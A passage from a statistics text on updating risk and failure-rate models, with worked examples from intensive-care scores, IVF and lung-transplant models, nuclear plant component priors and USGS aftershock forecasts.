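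The area under the curve was 0.92. This standard measure for such models is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The area depends only on how the model ranks patients, so doubling every patient's predicted odds of death would not change it.

The adult refits used far more patients. *The APACHE III prognostic system* (1991) used 17,440 admissions to 40 American hospitals and reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.90. The SAPS II researchers collected data on 13,152 patients from 137 units in 12 countries, fitted the score on 65% of them and tested it on the rest. *A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)* (1993) reports areas of 0.88 for the fitting group and 0.86 for the test group. Even if only one patient in ten had died, each study would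 have included more than 1,300 deaths.

To see what the refitting gained, we need the old and new scores on the same patients. Castella, Artigas and colleagues (1995), in *A comparison of severity of illness scoring systems for intensive care unit*, compared them for SAPS and for a rival, the Mortality Probability Model (MPM), which had fitted coefficients from the start. The APACHE figures below come from 10,393 patients in Scottish units.

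| Old and new version | Old version's weights | Patients compared | Area, old | Area, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPS, SAPS II | Expert panel | 4,605 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| APACHE II, APACHE III | Expert panel | 10,393 | 0.805 | 0.845 |
| MPM, MPM II at admission | Fitted | 4,605 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| MPM, MPM II after 24 hours | Fitted | 4,101 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The MPM rows suggest that replacing expert points with fitted coefficients accounted for only part of the gain. MPM already had fitted coefficients, and it improved by 0.01 to 0.04 when its designers refitted them on newer data from many more units. SAPS II and APACHE III also had newer data from many more units, and they used variables that the older versions lacked. SAPS II had another advantage in this test because the test patients came from the same units and the same three months as the patients used to fit it. It still ranked patients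 well in Scotland, with an area of 0.843.

None of the models was well calibrated, meaning that their forecast death rates did not match the actual rates in Scotland. APACHE II, whose points were chosen by a panel, came closest. A statistic that adds up the gaps between expected and observed deaths, and would be around 10 for a perfect model, was 67 for APACHE II, 142 for SAPS II and 366 for APACHE III. The newer scores were better at ranking patients by how sick they were, but their forecasts needed more correction.

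Livingston (1999), in *An evaluation of intensive care severity of illness scoring models*, customised APACHE II, SAPS II and MPM II to Scottish data by logistic regression. All three became significantly more accurate, but only SAPS II then passed the calibration test. Scottish units nevertheless stayed with APACHE II. *Recalibration of Apache II*, from the Scottish intensive-care audit group (SICSAG), describes the new diagnosis coefficients used in the units' monthly reports from November 2012. These were based on three to five years of Scottish data and replaced coefficients dating from 1985.

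### Four ways to update an old model

A health service that adopts a score developed elsewhere rarely has 13,000 patients to refit it on. Like the purchasing manager, it can recalibrate the score with a new intercept, or with a new intercept and a common multiplier, or it can refit the score. It can also shrink the refitted coefficients towards their recalibrated values, setting each one between the two estimates.

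Ratna, Bhattacharya and McLernon (2023) applied both kinds of recalibration and a refit to the IVF model from the first section, using data from 91,035 women. The table gives some of the coefficients they published, on the log-odds scale.

| Predictor | Original | New intercept | Intercept and multiplier | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Third treatment cycle, compared with first | −0.411 | −0.411 | −0.306 | −0.388 |
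| Each year of infertility | −0.029 | −0.029 | −0.022 | −0.016 |
| No earlier pregnancy | −0.077 | −0.077 | −0.057 | −0.143 |
| Blocked or damaged tubes | −0.096 | −0.096 | −0.071 | −0.091 |
| Failure to ovulate | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.139 |
| Unexplained infertility | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.057 |
| ICSI rather than ordinary IVF | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |

In the last column, the coefficients for the third cycle, tubal problems and unexplained infertility are all about 0.95 times their original values because they share a multiplier. In this partial refit, Ratna and colleagues gave separate adjustments only to the predictors whose effects had changed, such as ICSI. Without those separate adjustments, the shared multiplier is 0.74, a compromise between coefficients that were still about right and a few that were far off.

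Some of the refitted coefficients are less reliable than the sample size suggests. The British fertility regulator had stopped recording earlier pregnancies, and the length of infertility was missing for 97% of the women. Ratna and colleagues filled in both variables with a statistical model based on older records. The pregnancy coefficient therefore changed from −0.077 to −0.143 without any new observations of earlier pregnancies.

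They chose the refit because its forecasts matched the observed birth rates best. A second model also uses results from the first cycle, such as the number of eggs collected. Even with data on 91,000 women, estimating just an intercept and a multiplier calibrated that model better than refitting it, so they kept the simpler version.

Shrinking a refit towards the recalibrated values needs a rule for how far to move. Nieboer, Vergouwe and colleagues (2016), in *Improving prediction models with new markers*, use

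new coefficient = c × refitted value + (1 − c) × recalibrated value

with c = (χ² − df)/χ², or zero if that is negative. Here χ² is twice the amount by which the refit's total log loss is below the recalibrated model's, and df is how many more numbers the refit estimates. Useless extra numbers would still produce a χ² of about df by chance, which is why the formula subtracts it. Suppose a refit with eight predictors lowers the total log loss by 7 compared with recalibration. Then χ² is 14, df is 7 and c is 0.5, and the ICSI coefficient would land halfway between 0.161 and −0.006, at 0.08. If the total fell by 3.5 or less, c would be zero and the recalibrated values would stand.

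Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, reach a similar result by penalizing each coefficient's distance from its recalibrated value. They choose the penalty's strength by holding out a tenth of the patients at a time and finding which strength gives the best forecasts for those patients. They also describe a *closed testing procedure* for choosing between the methods. The statistician keeps the old model unless a full refit fits significantly better. If it does, the statistician tests the refit against the old model with a new intercept, then against the old model with a new intercept and a multiplier, and stops at the first version that the refit does not fit significantly better than.

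Their example was a model for pregnancies that doctors cannot locate on ultrasound. The original fit used data from 197 women, only 12 of whom had an ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb). With data from 1,422 later patients, 128 of whom had ectopic pregnancies, the procedure selected a refit, and the penalty improved the refitted model's calibration.

### Updating every three months

Those studies update a model once, but a service that keeps collecting outcomes can update its model repeatedly. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) tested repeated updating in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*. They fitted a model of death within a year of a lung transplant on 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 508 died. They then tested five strategies on 10,948 transplants, with 1,449 deaths, between 2010 and 2015.

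The data covered 24 quarters, with about 456 transplants and 60 deaths in each. For each strategy, the researchers updated the model on one quarter and scored it on the next, so they never scored a model on patients whose outcomes it had already used. They repeated this with *sliding windows* that added older quarters to the newest one. The table gives results for the shortest and longest windows. The calibration slope is the common multiplier that would best correct the forecasts on new patients, so 1 is ideal.

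| Strategy | Numbers fitted each time | Brier score, 1 quarter | Area | Calibration slope | Brier score, 8 quarters | Area | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.113 | 0.608 | 0.80 |
| Intercept and multiplier | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.113 | 0.607 | 0.92 |
| Closed testing | 0 to 15 | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.114 | 0.600 | 0.64 |
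| Refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

The model refitted on a single quarter had a calibration slope of 0.02, so the differences it forecast between patients were almost entirely noise. It got the overall death rate right, as any fit with an intercept does, and that was enough to match the Brier score of the unchanged model. Closed testing selected a refit on 5 of the 24 occasions, and those refits probably explain much of its poor slope. With eight quarters of data, refitting matched recalibration on the Brier score, but it never did better.

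The break-even reasoning from the previous section explains most of this. Fitting 15 numbers on 456 patients adds an average of 15/(2 × 456), or 0.016, to each forecast's log loss. At a death rate of 13%, predictors with an area under the ROC curve of 0.60 reduce log loss by only about 0.007 compared with giving everyone the average rate, if the log-odds are bell-shaped among both survivors and deaths. The refit therefore added about twice as much log loss as all the predictors could remove, even with perfect coefficients. Fitting two numbers adds 0.002.

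The gains from recalibration were also modest in absolute terms. A constant forecast of 13.2% for every patient would have had a Brier score of 0.115, better than the untouched model and only 0.002 worse than the best updating strategy. Deaths had fallen from 17.8% of patients in the baseline period to 13.2%, and most of the improvement from updating came from correcting for that fall. Refitting would have improved the forecasts more in a model with more informative predictors.

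A real transplant service would also have done a little worse than the table shows. The researchers updated the model on each quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, but it takes a year to learn whether a patient survives the year. In practice, the newest patients the service could use for an update would be from at least a year earlier.

### Ten events per coefficient

The quarterly refit had about four deaths for each coefficient it estimated. Many textbooks advise against fitting a model with fewer than ten events per coefficient.

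The usual source for the rule of ten deaths per predictor is a 1996 simulation by Peduzzi and colleagues. They fitted a logistic model with seven predictors to data from a trial of 673 heart patients, 252 of whom had died. Treating that model as the truth, they generated 500 artificial samples at each of several ratios, from 2 to 25 deaths per predictor. At ten or more, they found no major problems. Below ten, the coefficient estimates could be biased in either direction, and the usual confidence intervals became unreliable.

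In *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (2016), van Smeden and colleagues argued that the evidence for this rule was weak. They traced much of the disagreement between earlier simulation studies to separation, which makes some estimates infinite. A few samples with separation can dominate an average over hundreds, so the result depends on whether researchers discard those samples or keep the software's estimates. Van Smeden and colleagues also found that the size of small-sample errors depends on factors other than the number of events per variable, including the total number of cases.

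Riley and colleagues then replaced the fixed ratio with a calculation. They ask how many cases a model needs before the expected overfitting is small, which in their main criterion means an expected calibration slope of at least 0.9 on new cases. Their formula uses a version of R², but in terms of log loss it comes very close to

n = 4.5 × k/G

where k is the number of coefficients apart from the intercept, and G is how much the model should lower the average log loss compared with giving everyone the average rate. This is nine times the number of cases at which the fitted model merely breaks even with the average rate. The forecaster has to guess G beforehand, for instance from a published model of the same outcome.

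The number of events this requires per coefficient varies widely. The lung transplant model has 14 coefficients and a G of about 0.0074, so it needs some 8,500 patients and 1,100 deaths, or about 80 deaths per coefficient. Collecting them would take nearly five years of American lung transplants. PRISM, which ranked patients far better, has 23 ranges, a death rate of 8% and an area under the curve of 0.90. Its G is about 0.10, so 1,000 patients with 80 deaths are enough, or between three and four deaths per coefficient.

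PRISM's designers had 116 deaths, or five per range, which is half as many as the rule of ten requires. This calculation helps explain why the score did so well on new patients. It somewhat understates the risk of overfitting, because the designers also used those deaths to choose 14 of 34 variables, and that kind of search overfits too.

In the transplant data, ten events per coefficient would have been far too few. A refit on eight quarters had about 480 deaths, or 32 per coefficient, three times what the rule requires. By the same reasoning as in the formula, its calibration slope should have been about 0.79, and it was 0.76. On four quarters, the expected slope was 0.66 and the actual slope was 0.53.

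Testing a model also requires enough events. In *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) cite a suggested minimum of 100 events and 100 non-events for judging a model's performance, and add that even larger samples can give imprecise estimates. In one review of COVID-19 models, 79% of the published validation studies had fewer than 100 events.

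### Why shrinkage can fail in a small sample

If a sample is too small, the standard advice is to shrink the coefficients. Overfitting tends to make fitted coefficients too large, so shrinking them all toward zero brings the average calibration slope closer to 1.

The forecaster has to estimate how far to pull them, usually from the same small sample, and the twenty late-delivery orders show how unstable that estimate can be. Nieboer and colleagues' formula can also shrink a slope towards zero, with χ² measuring how much better the model fits with the slope than without it. With 1 of the 12 familiar parts late, χ² is 2.55, so c is 0.61 and the slope shrinks from 1.89 to 1.15. With 2 late, χ² would be 1.09 and c only 0.09, so the slope would shrink from 1.10 to 0.10. That one delivery changes the plain estimate by 0.8 and the shrunk one by more than 1.

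The formula also shrinks slopes least in the samples where shrinkage is most needed, because when chance exaggerates a slope it exaggerates χ² too.

Nieboer and colleagues found that, in simulated samples of 100 patients, shrinkage brought the typical calibration slope of a refitted prostate cancer model closer to 1. It made little difference when they refitted the model on real patients from one of five European hospitals at a time, with 108 to 446 patients each, and tested it on the other four. The average calibration slope was 0.76 without shrinkage (range 0.42 to 1.08) and 0.75 with it (range 0.41 to 1.06). Debray and colleagues likewise warn that shrinkage methods can do very little when the sample is small.

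A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by fixing the strength of the penalty before seeing the data. Three common penalties each add a term to the log-likelihood or subtract one from it.

*Firth's correction* adds to the log-likelihood half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data fix the coefficients. In the delivery example, this amounted to adding half a case to each count. *Ridge* is the penalty on squared slopes from Chang's simulations. The *log-F* penalty adds artificial cases that bear on only one slope, not on the intercept. The usual form, log-F(2,2), adds one event and one non-event. As a prior, it corresponds to being 95% sure that the predictor multiplies the odds by something between 1/39 and 39. To centre it on a hand-set value of 1.0, the forecaster gives both artificial cases a starting log-odds of −1.0.

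Applying each one to the delivery data, with 3 of 8 new parts late and none, one or two of the 12 familiar parts late, gives these slopes:

| Method | None late | One late | Two late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Infinite | 1.89 | 1.10 |
| Shrinkage estimated from the data | Infinite | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| Firth | 2.77 | 1.58 | 0.98 |
| Ridge (prior standard deviation 1) | 1.11 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
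| Log-F(2,2), centred on 0 | 1.83 | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Log-F(2,2), centred on the hand-set 1.0 | 2.23 | 1.51 | 1.06 |

The fixed penalties all give finite estimates in every column, and these estimates move less than the maximum likelihood ones. They differ a good deal from one another because, with so few late orders, they depend heavily on the penalty. Only the last row uses the manager's judgement.

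Firth's correction penalises the intercept as well as the slope, so the forecasts no longer add up to the number of events. With none of the familiar parts late, they add up to 3.57 late orders when there were 3. Ridge and log-F keep the total right when applied to the slope alone. A forecaster who uses Firth's method to get finite slopes can restore the total by re-estimating the intercept afterwards.

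### Calibration drift

A model that was well calibrated when fitted becomes less so as patients and treatments change, a problem called *calibration drift*. *Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) IV* (2006) tested for it on American patients from 2002 and 2003, using versions of APACHE III that were 7 and 14 years old. Both versions ranked patients almost as well as the new model but predicted too many deaths, and the older version overpredicted by more. The old forecasts remained accurate for some diagnoses but not for others, apparently because treatment had changed.

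Moving a model to another country has much the same effect. According to Vincent and Moreno, calibration almost always deteriorates in a new population, while the ranking of patients hardly changes. A later version of SAPS, for example, ranked patients well but was poorly calibrated in 147 Italian units. Changing one or two numbers is enough in this situation, which is probably why recalibration did so well on the lung transplants.

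Recalibration can't correct for changes in individual effects. British IVF clinics moved towards transferring one embryo at a time after a national policy in 2007, and the share of couples with frozen embryos rose from 25% to 35%. The ICSI coefficient that shrank to about zero comes from the same period. Ratna and colleagues expect that their updated model has also drifted, since its data end in 2016.

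There is no agreed timetable for updating. Keegan, Gajic and Afessa (2011), in *Severity of illness scoring systems in the intensive care unit*, found limited data on how often to check a model and suggested that intensive-care scores may need upgrading every four years. The number of events is a better guide than the time elapsed, since a small service may not collect enough deaths in four years to estimate more than an intercept. *PRISM III* (1996), a later version of PRISM, based its data collection on the number of deaths. Each of its 32 children's units enrolled patients until at least 11 had died, for a total of 11,165 admissions and 543 deaths.

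Old outcomes are still somewhat useful after drift has begun. In the transplant comparison, refits improved steadily as older quarters entered the window, even though seven-eighths of the data in the longest window were old. For a model with 15 coefficients, having more deaths to fit to helped more than using older data hurt.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

Re-estimation assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. In hospitals, and in most places where forecasts are useful, people act on them, which can change the outcomes.

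Suppose the purchasing manager starts paying for express handling whenever the forecast chance of lateness is above 25%. At the hand-set values, every new part gets express handling, because its forecast is 26.9%, and no familiar part does. Suppose the true rates are 37.5% for new parts and 8.3% for familiar ones, and express handling halves the chance of a late delivery. After 200 orders, 15 of the 80 new parts and 10 of the 120 familiar ones have arrived late. A refit gives a slope of 0.93 and a forecast of 18.8% for new parts, which correctly describes new parts that received express handling. Because that forecast is below the threshold, the manager stops paying for express handling, and lateness among new parts goes back to 37.5%.

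The bias can also run the other way. If doctors give less treatment to patients whom a score marks as likely to die, more of them will die, and the next refit will confirm the score. Keegan and colleagues note that do-not-resuscitate status affects the outcome but most of the scores omit it. They advise against using the probabilities to decide an individual's treatment, and a recent review, *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care*, calls the scores advisory and recommends against admitting patients based on a score alone. Following that advice would limit this feedback but can't eliminate it if doctors see the scores at all.

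A forecast sometimes affects which outcomes can be observed. American transplant services use predicted survival after a lung transplant to help allocate donor lungs. Candidates with poor forecasts are less likely to get a transplant, so their forecasts are less likely to be tested.

Recording the intervention and including it as a predictor would not solve the problem in the delivery example, because the manager expedited every new part and no familiar one. Novelty and expediting are then identical as predictors, and no amount of data can separate their effects. The manager would have to leave some new parts on ordinary handling, preferably chosen at random, and fit the slope for novelty on those. The medical equivalent is a randomised trial. Ratna and colleagues recommend that models for deciding who should have treatment be built with data on treated and untreated patients, preferably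 from such trials, and say their own model should not be used to turn couples away.

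## Nuclear plant failure rates: estimating from zero or few failures

The lung transplant researchers had about 60 deaths per quarter to learn from. A nuclear plant may test a safety valve for years without a failure, but its engineers still need to estimate the probability that the valve will fail the next time they need it.

Nuclear plant failure rates are used in a *probabilistic risk assessment*, a model that splits an accident into steps. An event such as losing grid power first disrupts the plant, and several safety components then have to fail before the reactor core is damaged. The model multiplies the yearly frequency of the first event by the probabilities of the later failures, then adds the results for all the sequences that end in core damage.

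Suppose a plant can pump water to its steam generators with either an electric pump or a steam-driven one. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) puts the average chance of failing to start at 0.00059 for standby electric pumps and 0.0038 for steam-driven pumps that do this job. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail to start about twice in a million attempts, which is too rare to estimate by counting double failures. Multiplying these probabilities leaves out anything that disables both pumps at once, such as the same maintenance mistake, so the model has a separate probability for shared causes.

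### Borrowed rates in the first risk study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975, when few reactors had run for long. NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) lists the study's failure rates, which came from the armed forces, NASA and general industry as well as from nuclear plants. For each component, the analysts collected values from these sources and drew a range that covered about 90% of them. Experienced engineers judged how much weight each source deserved. The range for the probability that a diesel generator would fail to start ran from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

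The top of most ranges was ten to a hundred times the bottom. The analysts accepted such wide ranges because they only needed the final risk to within about a factor of ten. They also wanted the ranges to describe a population of 100 reactors, in which the same kind of pump might be more reliable at one plant than at another.

To check the ranges, they used the 1972 records of 17 plants, which included 303 relevant failures. For each kind of failure, they divided the number of failures by the total hours the relevant components had been in place, which gives the maximum likelihood estimate of a constant failure rate. The results were consistent with the ranges, but this was a weak test because the ranges were partly based on nuclear experience.

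### Why maximum likelihood gives zero

Engineers call each test or real use of a component a *demand*. Suppose a plant tests each of four similar valves monthly. After a little over four years, it has recorded 200 demands and no failures.

If p is the valve's probability of failure per demand, the likelihood of 200 demands without a failure is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is largest at p = 0. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore zero, which implies that the valve cannot fail. In a risk model, this estimate would remove every accident sequence that includes the valve's failure, however unreliable the other components were.

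Seeing no failures in 200 demands is weak evidence that a valve never fails. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 82%. Even at a rate of 1.5%, the chance would be about 5%.

Nuclear analysts often use the Jeffreys prior, which for a single proportion gives the same estimate as Firth's correction. With no failures in 200 demands, that estimate is 0.5/201, or about 0.0025. The estimate is no longer zero, but if similar valves elsewhere fail once in 1,000 demands, a plant with no failures is assigned a rate two and a half times the average. The plant's engineers need a way to include what they know about the other valves.

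### A prior as imaginary data

The usual choice is a *beta distribution*, whose density at p is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

and whose mean is α/(α + β). The likelihood of x failures in n demands is proportional to p^x × (1 − p)^(n−x). Multiplying the two gives another beta distribution, with α + x in place of α and β + n − x in place of β. The updated mean is

(α + x)/(α + β + n).

The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier record of α failures and β successes. A Beta(0.5, 499.5) prior, which has a mean of 0.001, is equivalent to half a failure in 500 imaginary demands. The table gives the estimates after 200 real demands and how often a valve with a true failure rate of 0.001 would produce each record.

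| Failures in 200 demands | Maximum likelihood | With the prior | Chance at a true rate of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0007 | 82% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0021 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.0036 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.0050 | 0.1% |

Like the normal prior on the slope for late deliveries, this gives a weighted average of the prior mean and the maximum likelihood estimate. The weights are the numbers of demands, 500 for the prior and 200 for the plant. The plant's own record will count as much as the prior after 500 demands, which would take these four valves about ten years.

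For a component that has to keep running, the data are the number of failures and the hours run, and the matching prior is a *gamma distribution*. It works the same way, adding α imaginary failures in β imaginary hours, so the updated mean after x failures in t hours is (α + x)/(β + t). For electric pumps that normally run, Ma and colleagues give a prior of 1.97 failures in 872,000 hours, or about 2.3 failures per million hours. If one such pump has failed once in ten years (87,600 hours), maximum likelihood gives 11.4 failures per million hours and the updated estimate is 3.1. If it has not failed, maximum likelihood gives zero and the updated estimate is 2.1.

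### When the record contradicts the prior

Three failures in 200 demands give an updated estimate of 0.005, which may be too high or too low. If the valves are ordinary and the plant was unlucky, the rate is still about 0.001. If the plant has a bad batch of valves, or corrodes them, the rate is probably closer to 0.015. The formula averages these two rates and gives no indication that the failure count is unusual.

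At a true rate of 0.001, the chance of three or more failures in 200 demands is about one in a thousand. That overstates the conflict between the prior and the data, because the prior, Beta(0.5, 499.5), puts 90% of its probability between 0.000004 and 0.0038, and failures are much more likely near the top of that range. The NRC's parameter estimation handbook, NUREG/CR-6823, recommends averaging the chance over the prior distribution. The average is about one in 120 for this prior and about one in 570 for Beta(5, 4995), a narrower prior with the same mean.

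If the averaged probability is very small, the handbook advises questioning whether the prior suits this plant before relying on the updated figure. Ma and colleagues also want this check before anyone combines their averages with a plant's own data, and O'Reilly's *Generic Failure Data* repeats the caution. The engineers might read the reports of the three failures to see whether they share a cause, or find out whether the valves elsewhere do the same job in the same conditions. If the plant does differ, they need a wider prior or one based on more similar valves.

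The check will also raise some false alarms. A plant model may need rates for 150 combinations of component and failure type. If every prior were right and each had a 0.8% chance of a record this surprising, the engineers would still find about one apparent conflict.

### Priors from a population of plants

Since the Reactor Safety Study, US plants have built up a large record of their own. An early set of generic failure rates for NRC combined estimates from published risk studies of individual plants, with upper bounds based on how much the plants differed. NRC later commissioned averages for about 50 types of component, using failure data from 1998 to 2002. Ma notes in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* that the industry widely uses NRC's figures as generic inputs to models of particular plants.

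The main method for turning many plants' records into a prior is *empirical Bayes*. It assumes that each plant has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with unknown α and β. The analyst again uses maximum likelihood, choosing the α and β that make all the plants' failure counts most probable. This estimates how the rates vary between plants rather than the rate at one plant. Seismologists can build priors for aftershocks from similar regions in much the same way.

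Suppose ten plants have each had 1,000 demands. Four have had 4, 3, 2 and 1 failures, and the other six have had none. The estimates are α = 0.52 and β = 525, so the fitted prior is very close to the Beta(0.5, 499.5) in the valve example. This prior lowers the estimate for the plant with four failures from 0.004 to 0.0030 and raises the estimate for each plant with none from zero to 0.0003.

If each plant had exactly one failure, the total would be the same, but the plants would differ less than expected from chance alone. The likelihood would keep rising as α and β grew together, so there would be no finite estimate, much as with the delivery model when no familiar part came late. In this case, Ma and colleagues pool all the plants' data and add the Jeffreys half-failure, which gives 10.5 failures in 10,001 demands. They also do this when empirical Bayes gives an extremely wide distribution.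 Pooling then is hard to defend if someone wants a prior for a single plant, because the wide distribution suggests that plants differ greatly, while pooling assumes they don't differ at all.

Pooling also handles cases in which no plant has recorded a failure. Between 2006 and 2020, the check valves in the data opened on all 44,791 demands. The pooled estimate is half a failure in 44,792 demands, or about 1 in 90,000.

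### Why the width matters more than the centre

The same valves can have very different priors for two kinds of failure. Between 2006 and 2020, air-operated valves had 165,942 demands, with 50 failures to open and 27 failures to close. Ma and colleagues used pooled data for failures to open and empirical Bayes for failures to close. In the table, both serve as priors for a plant with 200 demands of its own. The last row keeps the pooled mean for failures to open but reduces the number of imaginary failures to 0.5.

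| Prior | Imaginary failures | Imaginary demands | Mean | After 0 failures | After 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to open, pooled | 50.5 | 165,943 | 0.00030 | 0.00030 | 0.00032 |
| Fails to close, empirical Bayes | 0.64 | 3,381 | 0.00019 | 0.00018 | 0.0010 |
| Fails to open, half a failure | 0.5 | 1,643 | 0.00030 | 0.00027 | 0.0019 |

After three failures, the estimate from the pooled prior has barely changed. The second prior started with a lower mean, but its estimate is now three times higher than the pooled one. The pooled distribution is narrow because 50 failures are enough to estimate the industry's average precisely, but that doesn't show how far a particular plant might be from the average.

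A prior centred on the wrong rate does lasting harm only if it is narrow. Suppose one plant's valves fail to open at a rate of 0.003, ten times the average, and its observed failures match that rate exactly. With a prior worth half an imaginary failure, the estimate reaches half the true rate after about 1,300 demands, which would take about 12 years at the industry's average of roughly 110 valve demands per reactor per year. With the pooled prior, it takes about 132,000 demands, or about 1,200 years.

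Wide priors have a drawback too, because they make the estimate more sensitive to chance failures. At an ordinary plant, one chance failure in 200 demands would raise the estimate from 0.0003 to 0.0008 under the half-failure prior but would hardly change it under the pooled prior.

Uncertainty about a failure rate also raises the estimated chance that components sharing that rate fail together. If two identical pumps share one uncertain failure rate p, the chance that both fail is the average of p², which is larger than the square of the average because a rate that is high for one pump is high for the other. With Beta(0.5, 499.5), the average of p² is 3 in a million, three times the square of the average. With Beta(5, 4995), it is only 1.2 times the square.

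When the NRC could not estimate the variation between plants, its original averages used a deliberately wide distribution, similar to the last row of the table, which was meant to be a suitable prior for a plant-specific update. Later editions dropped it because the agency mainly uses the averages directly in its own risk models, where the wide distributions made the final core damage frequency too uncertain. That is sensible for those models, but an engineer who uses a pooled distribution from the current tables as a prior for one plant will learn almost nothing from that plant's record.

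### Updates in the 2020s

The current averages use data from 2006 to 2020. Earlier editions all started in 1998 and added years, but Ma and colleagues switched to the latest 15 years so that the estimates would reflect recent performance and still have enough data. Many of the events that start an accident are so rare that their estimates needed data from longer periods. The transplant researchers also had to choose between recent outcomes and a larger number of them, but they used a two-year window.

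They also changed which outcomes count for relief valves, which open to release excess pressure. An earlier study had combined tests with real demands, but the new one uses only real demands because they better represent how the valves behave in an operating plant. This leaves fewer outcomes, but including tests would bias the estimate if valves fail at a different rate in tests than in use, however many tests there were.

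According to the NRC's *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases*, the agency updates the averages every four or five years and planned the next update, with data through 2025, for around 2026. Engineers can add their plant's failures and demands to the prior at any time between updates.

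## Aftershock forecasts: one parameter updated within hours

The four valves in the nuclear example would need about ten years for their own record to count as much as the prior. After a large earthquake, or *mainshock*, seismologists can reach that point within minutes, because the mainshock sets off dozens or thousands of smaller aftershocks and each one recorded adds data.

After earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in the contiguous United States, the US Geological Survey (USGS) posts forecasts of how many aftershocks to expect over the next day, week, month and year. It starts with coefficients from earlier aftershock sequences and usually re-estimates only one of them.

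### The rate formula

The formula comes from the seismologists Paul Reasenberg and Lucile Jones, who published it in 1989. At t days after a mainshock of magnitude Mₘ, the daily rate of aftershocks of magnitude M or more is

rate = 10^(a + b·(Mₘ − M)) × (t + c)^(−p).

The parameter b sets how fast the number of aftershocks grows as magnitude decreases. With b = 1, there are ten times as many aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more as of magnitude 4 or more. The parameter p sets how fast the rate falls with time. With p = 1, the rate on the tenth day is about a tenth of the rate on the first. The parameter c is a short delay, often a few minutes to an hour, before the decay sets in. Without it, the formula would give an infinite rate at t = 0.

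The parameter a is the *productivity*. The expected number of aftershocks at every magnitude and time is proportional to 10^a, so raising a by 0.3 doubles it.

*Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026) lists generic values for each type of region. For southern California they are a = −2.30, b = 1, p = 0.83 and c = 0.0033 days (about five minutes). After a magnitude 6 mainshock, these values give 18 aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more on the first day and another 23 over the following 30 days.

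### Generic, sequence-specific and Bayesian values

USGS describes three sets of parameter values. The *generic* values come from past sequences in similar places, so they are hand-set in the sense used here. The *sequence-specific* values are maximum likelihood estimates from the aftershocks recorded so far. The *Bayesian* values combine the two by multiplying the generic distribution of *a* by the likelihood of the current aftershocks.

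The first generic values came from 62 California sequences between 1933 and 1987. Reasenberg and Jones fitted each sequence by maximum likelihood and took the medians: a = −1.67, b = 0.91, p = 1.08 and c = 0.05. *Computer Programs ASPAR, GSAS and ENAS and APROB* (Reasenberg, 1994) reprints the work.

These values turned out to be too high on average. Hardebeck, Llenos and colleagues (2018), in *Updated California aftershock parameters*, refitted the model to sequences since 1980 and found lower productivity. They think the main reason is that the earlier analysis left out sequences with few aftershocks. That selection also affects any forecast that borrows the earlier coefficients. For the magnitude 6 example, the 1989 values give 39 aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more on the first day, about twice as many as the newer southern California values give.

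Page, van der Elst and colleagues (2016), in *Three ingredients for Improved global aftershock forecasts*, found that average productivity also differs between tectonic regions, by almost a factor of ten. They estimated how much productivity varies between sequences within a region, and USGS uses that spread as the prior. In southern California, the prior is a normal distribution with mean −2.30 and standard deviation 0.50. A sequence one standard deviation above the mean has about three times as many aftershocks as average, and 95% of sequences should fall between roughly a tenth and ten times the average.

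USGS accounts for this spread in the forecast. It calculates the expected number of aftershocks for each value of a on a grid, allows for random variation around that number, and averages the results, weighting each by the probability of that value of a. For the magnitude 6 example, the chance of at least one aftershock of magnitude 5 or more in the first week is 26% if a is exactly −2.30, and 33% when averaged over the prior. The average is higher because unusually productive sequences raise the chance more than unproductive ones lower it.

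The system switches from generic to Bayesian values on a fixed schedule published by USGS (2021). It starts forecasts 10, 30 and 50 minutes and 2 hours after the mainshock, and issues each one ten minutes later. These are the only 4 of the 75 scheduled forecasts that use the generic values alone. From hour 4 the system uses the Bayesian values. It updates the forecast four times between then and the end of the first day, daily for two weeks, and then less and less often until a year has passed.

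Forecasters wait 20 minutes before issuing the first forecast so that the estimate of the mainshock's magnitude can settle. With b = 1, an error of 0.2 in that magnitude changes the forecast by a factor of 1.6. The formula contains the magnitude only in the sum a + b·Mₘ, so a later update of a also corrects most of the effect of a wrong magnitude.

### Estimating productivity from a count

The likelihood for a rate model resembles the one for late deliveries, except that time is continuous. Each recorded aftershock contributes the rate at the moment it happened, and the stretches without aftershocks contribute the probability that nothing happened. The log-likelihood is therefore

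Σ ln(rate at each aftershock) − (expected number in the whole period).

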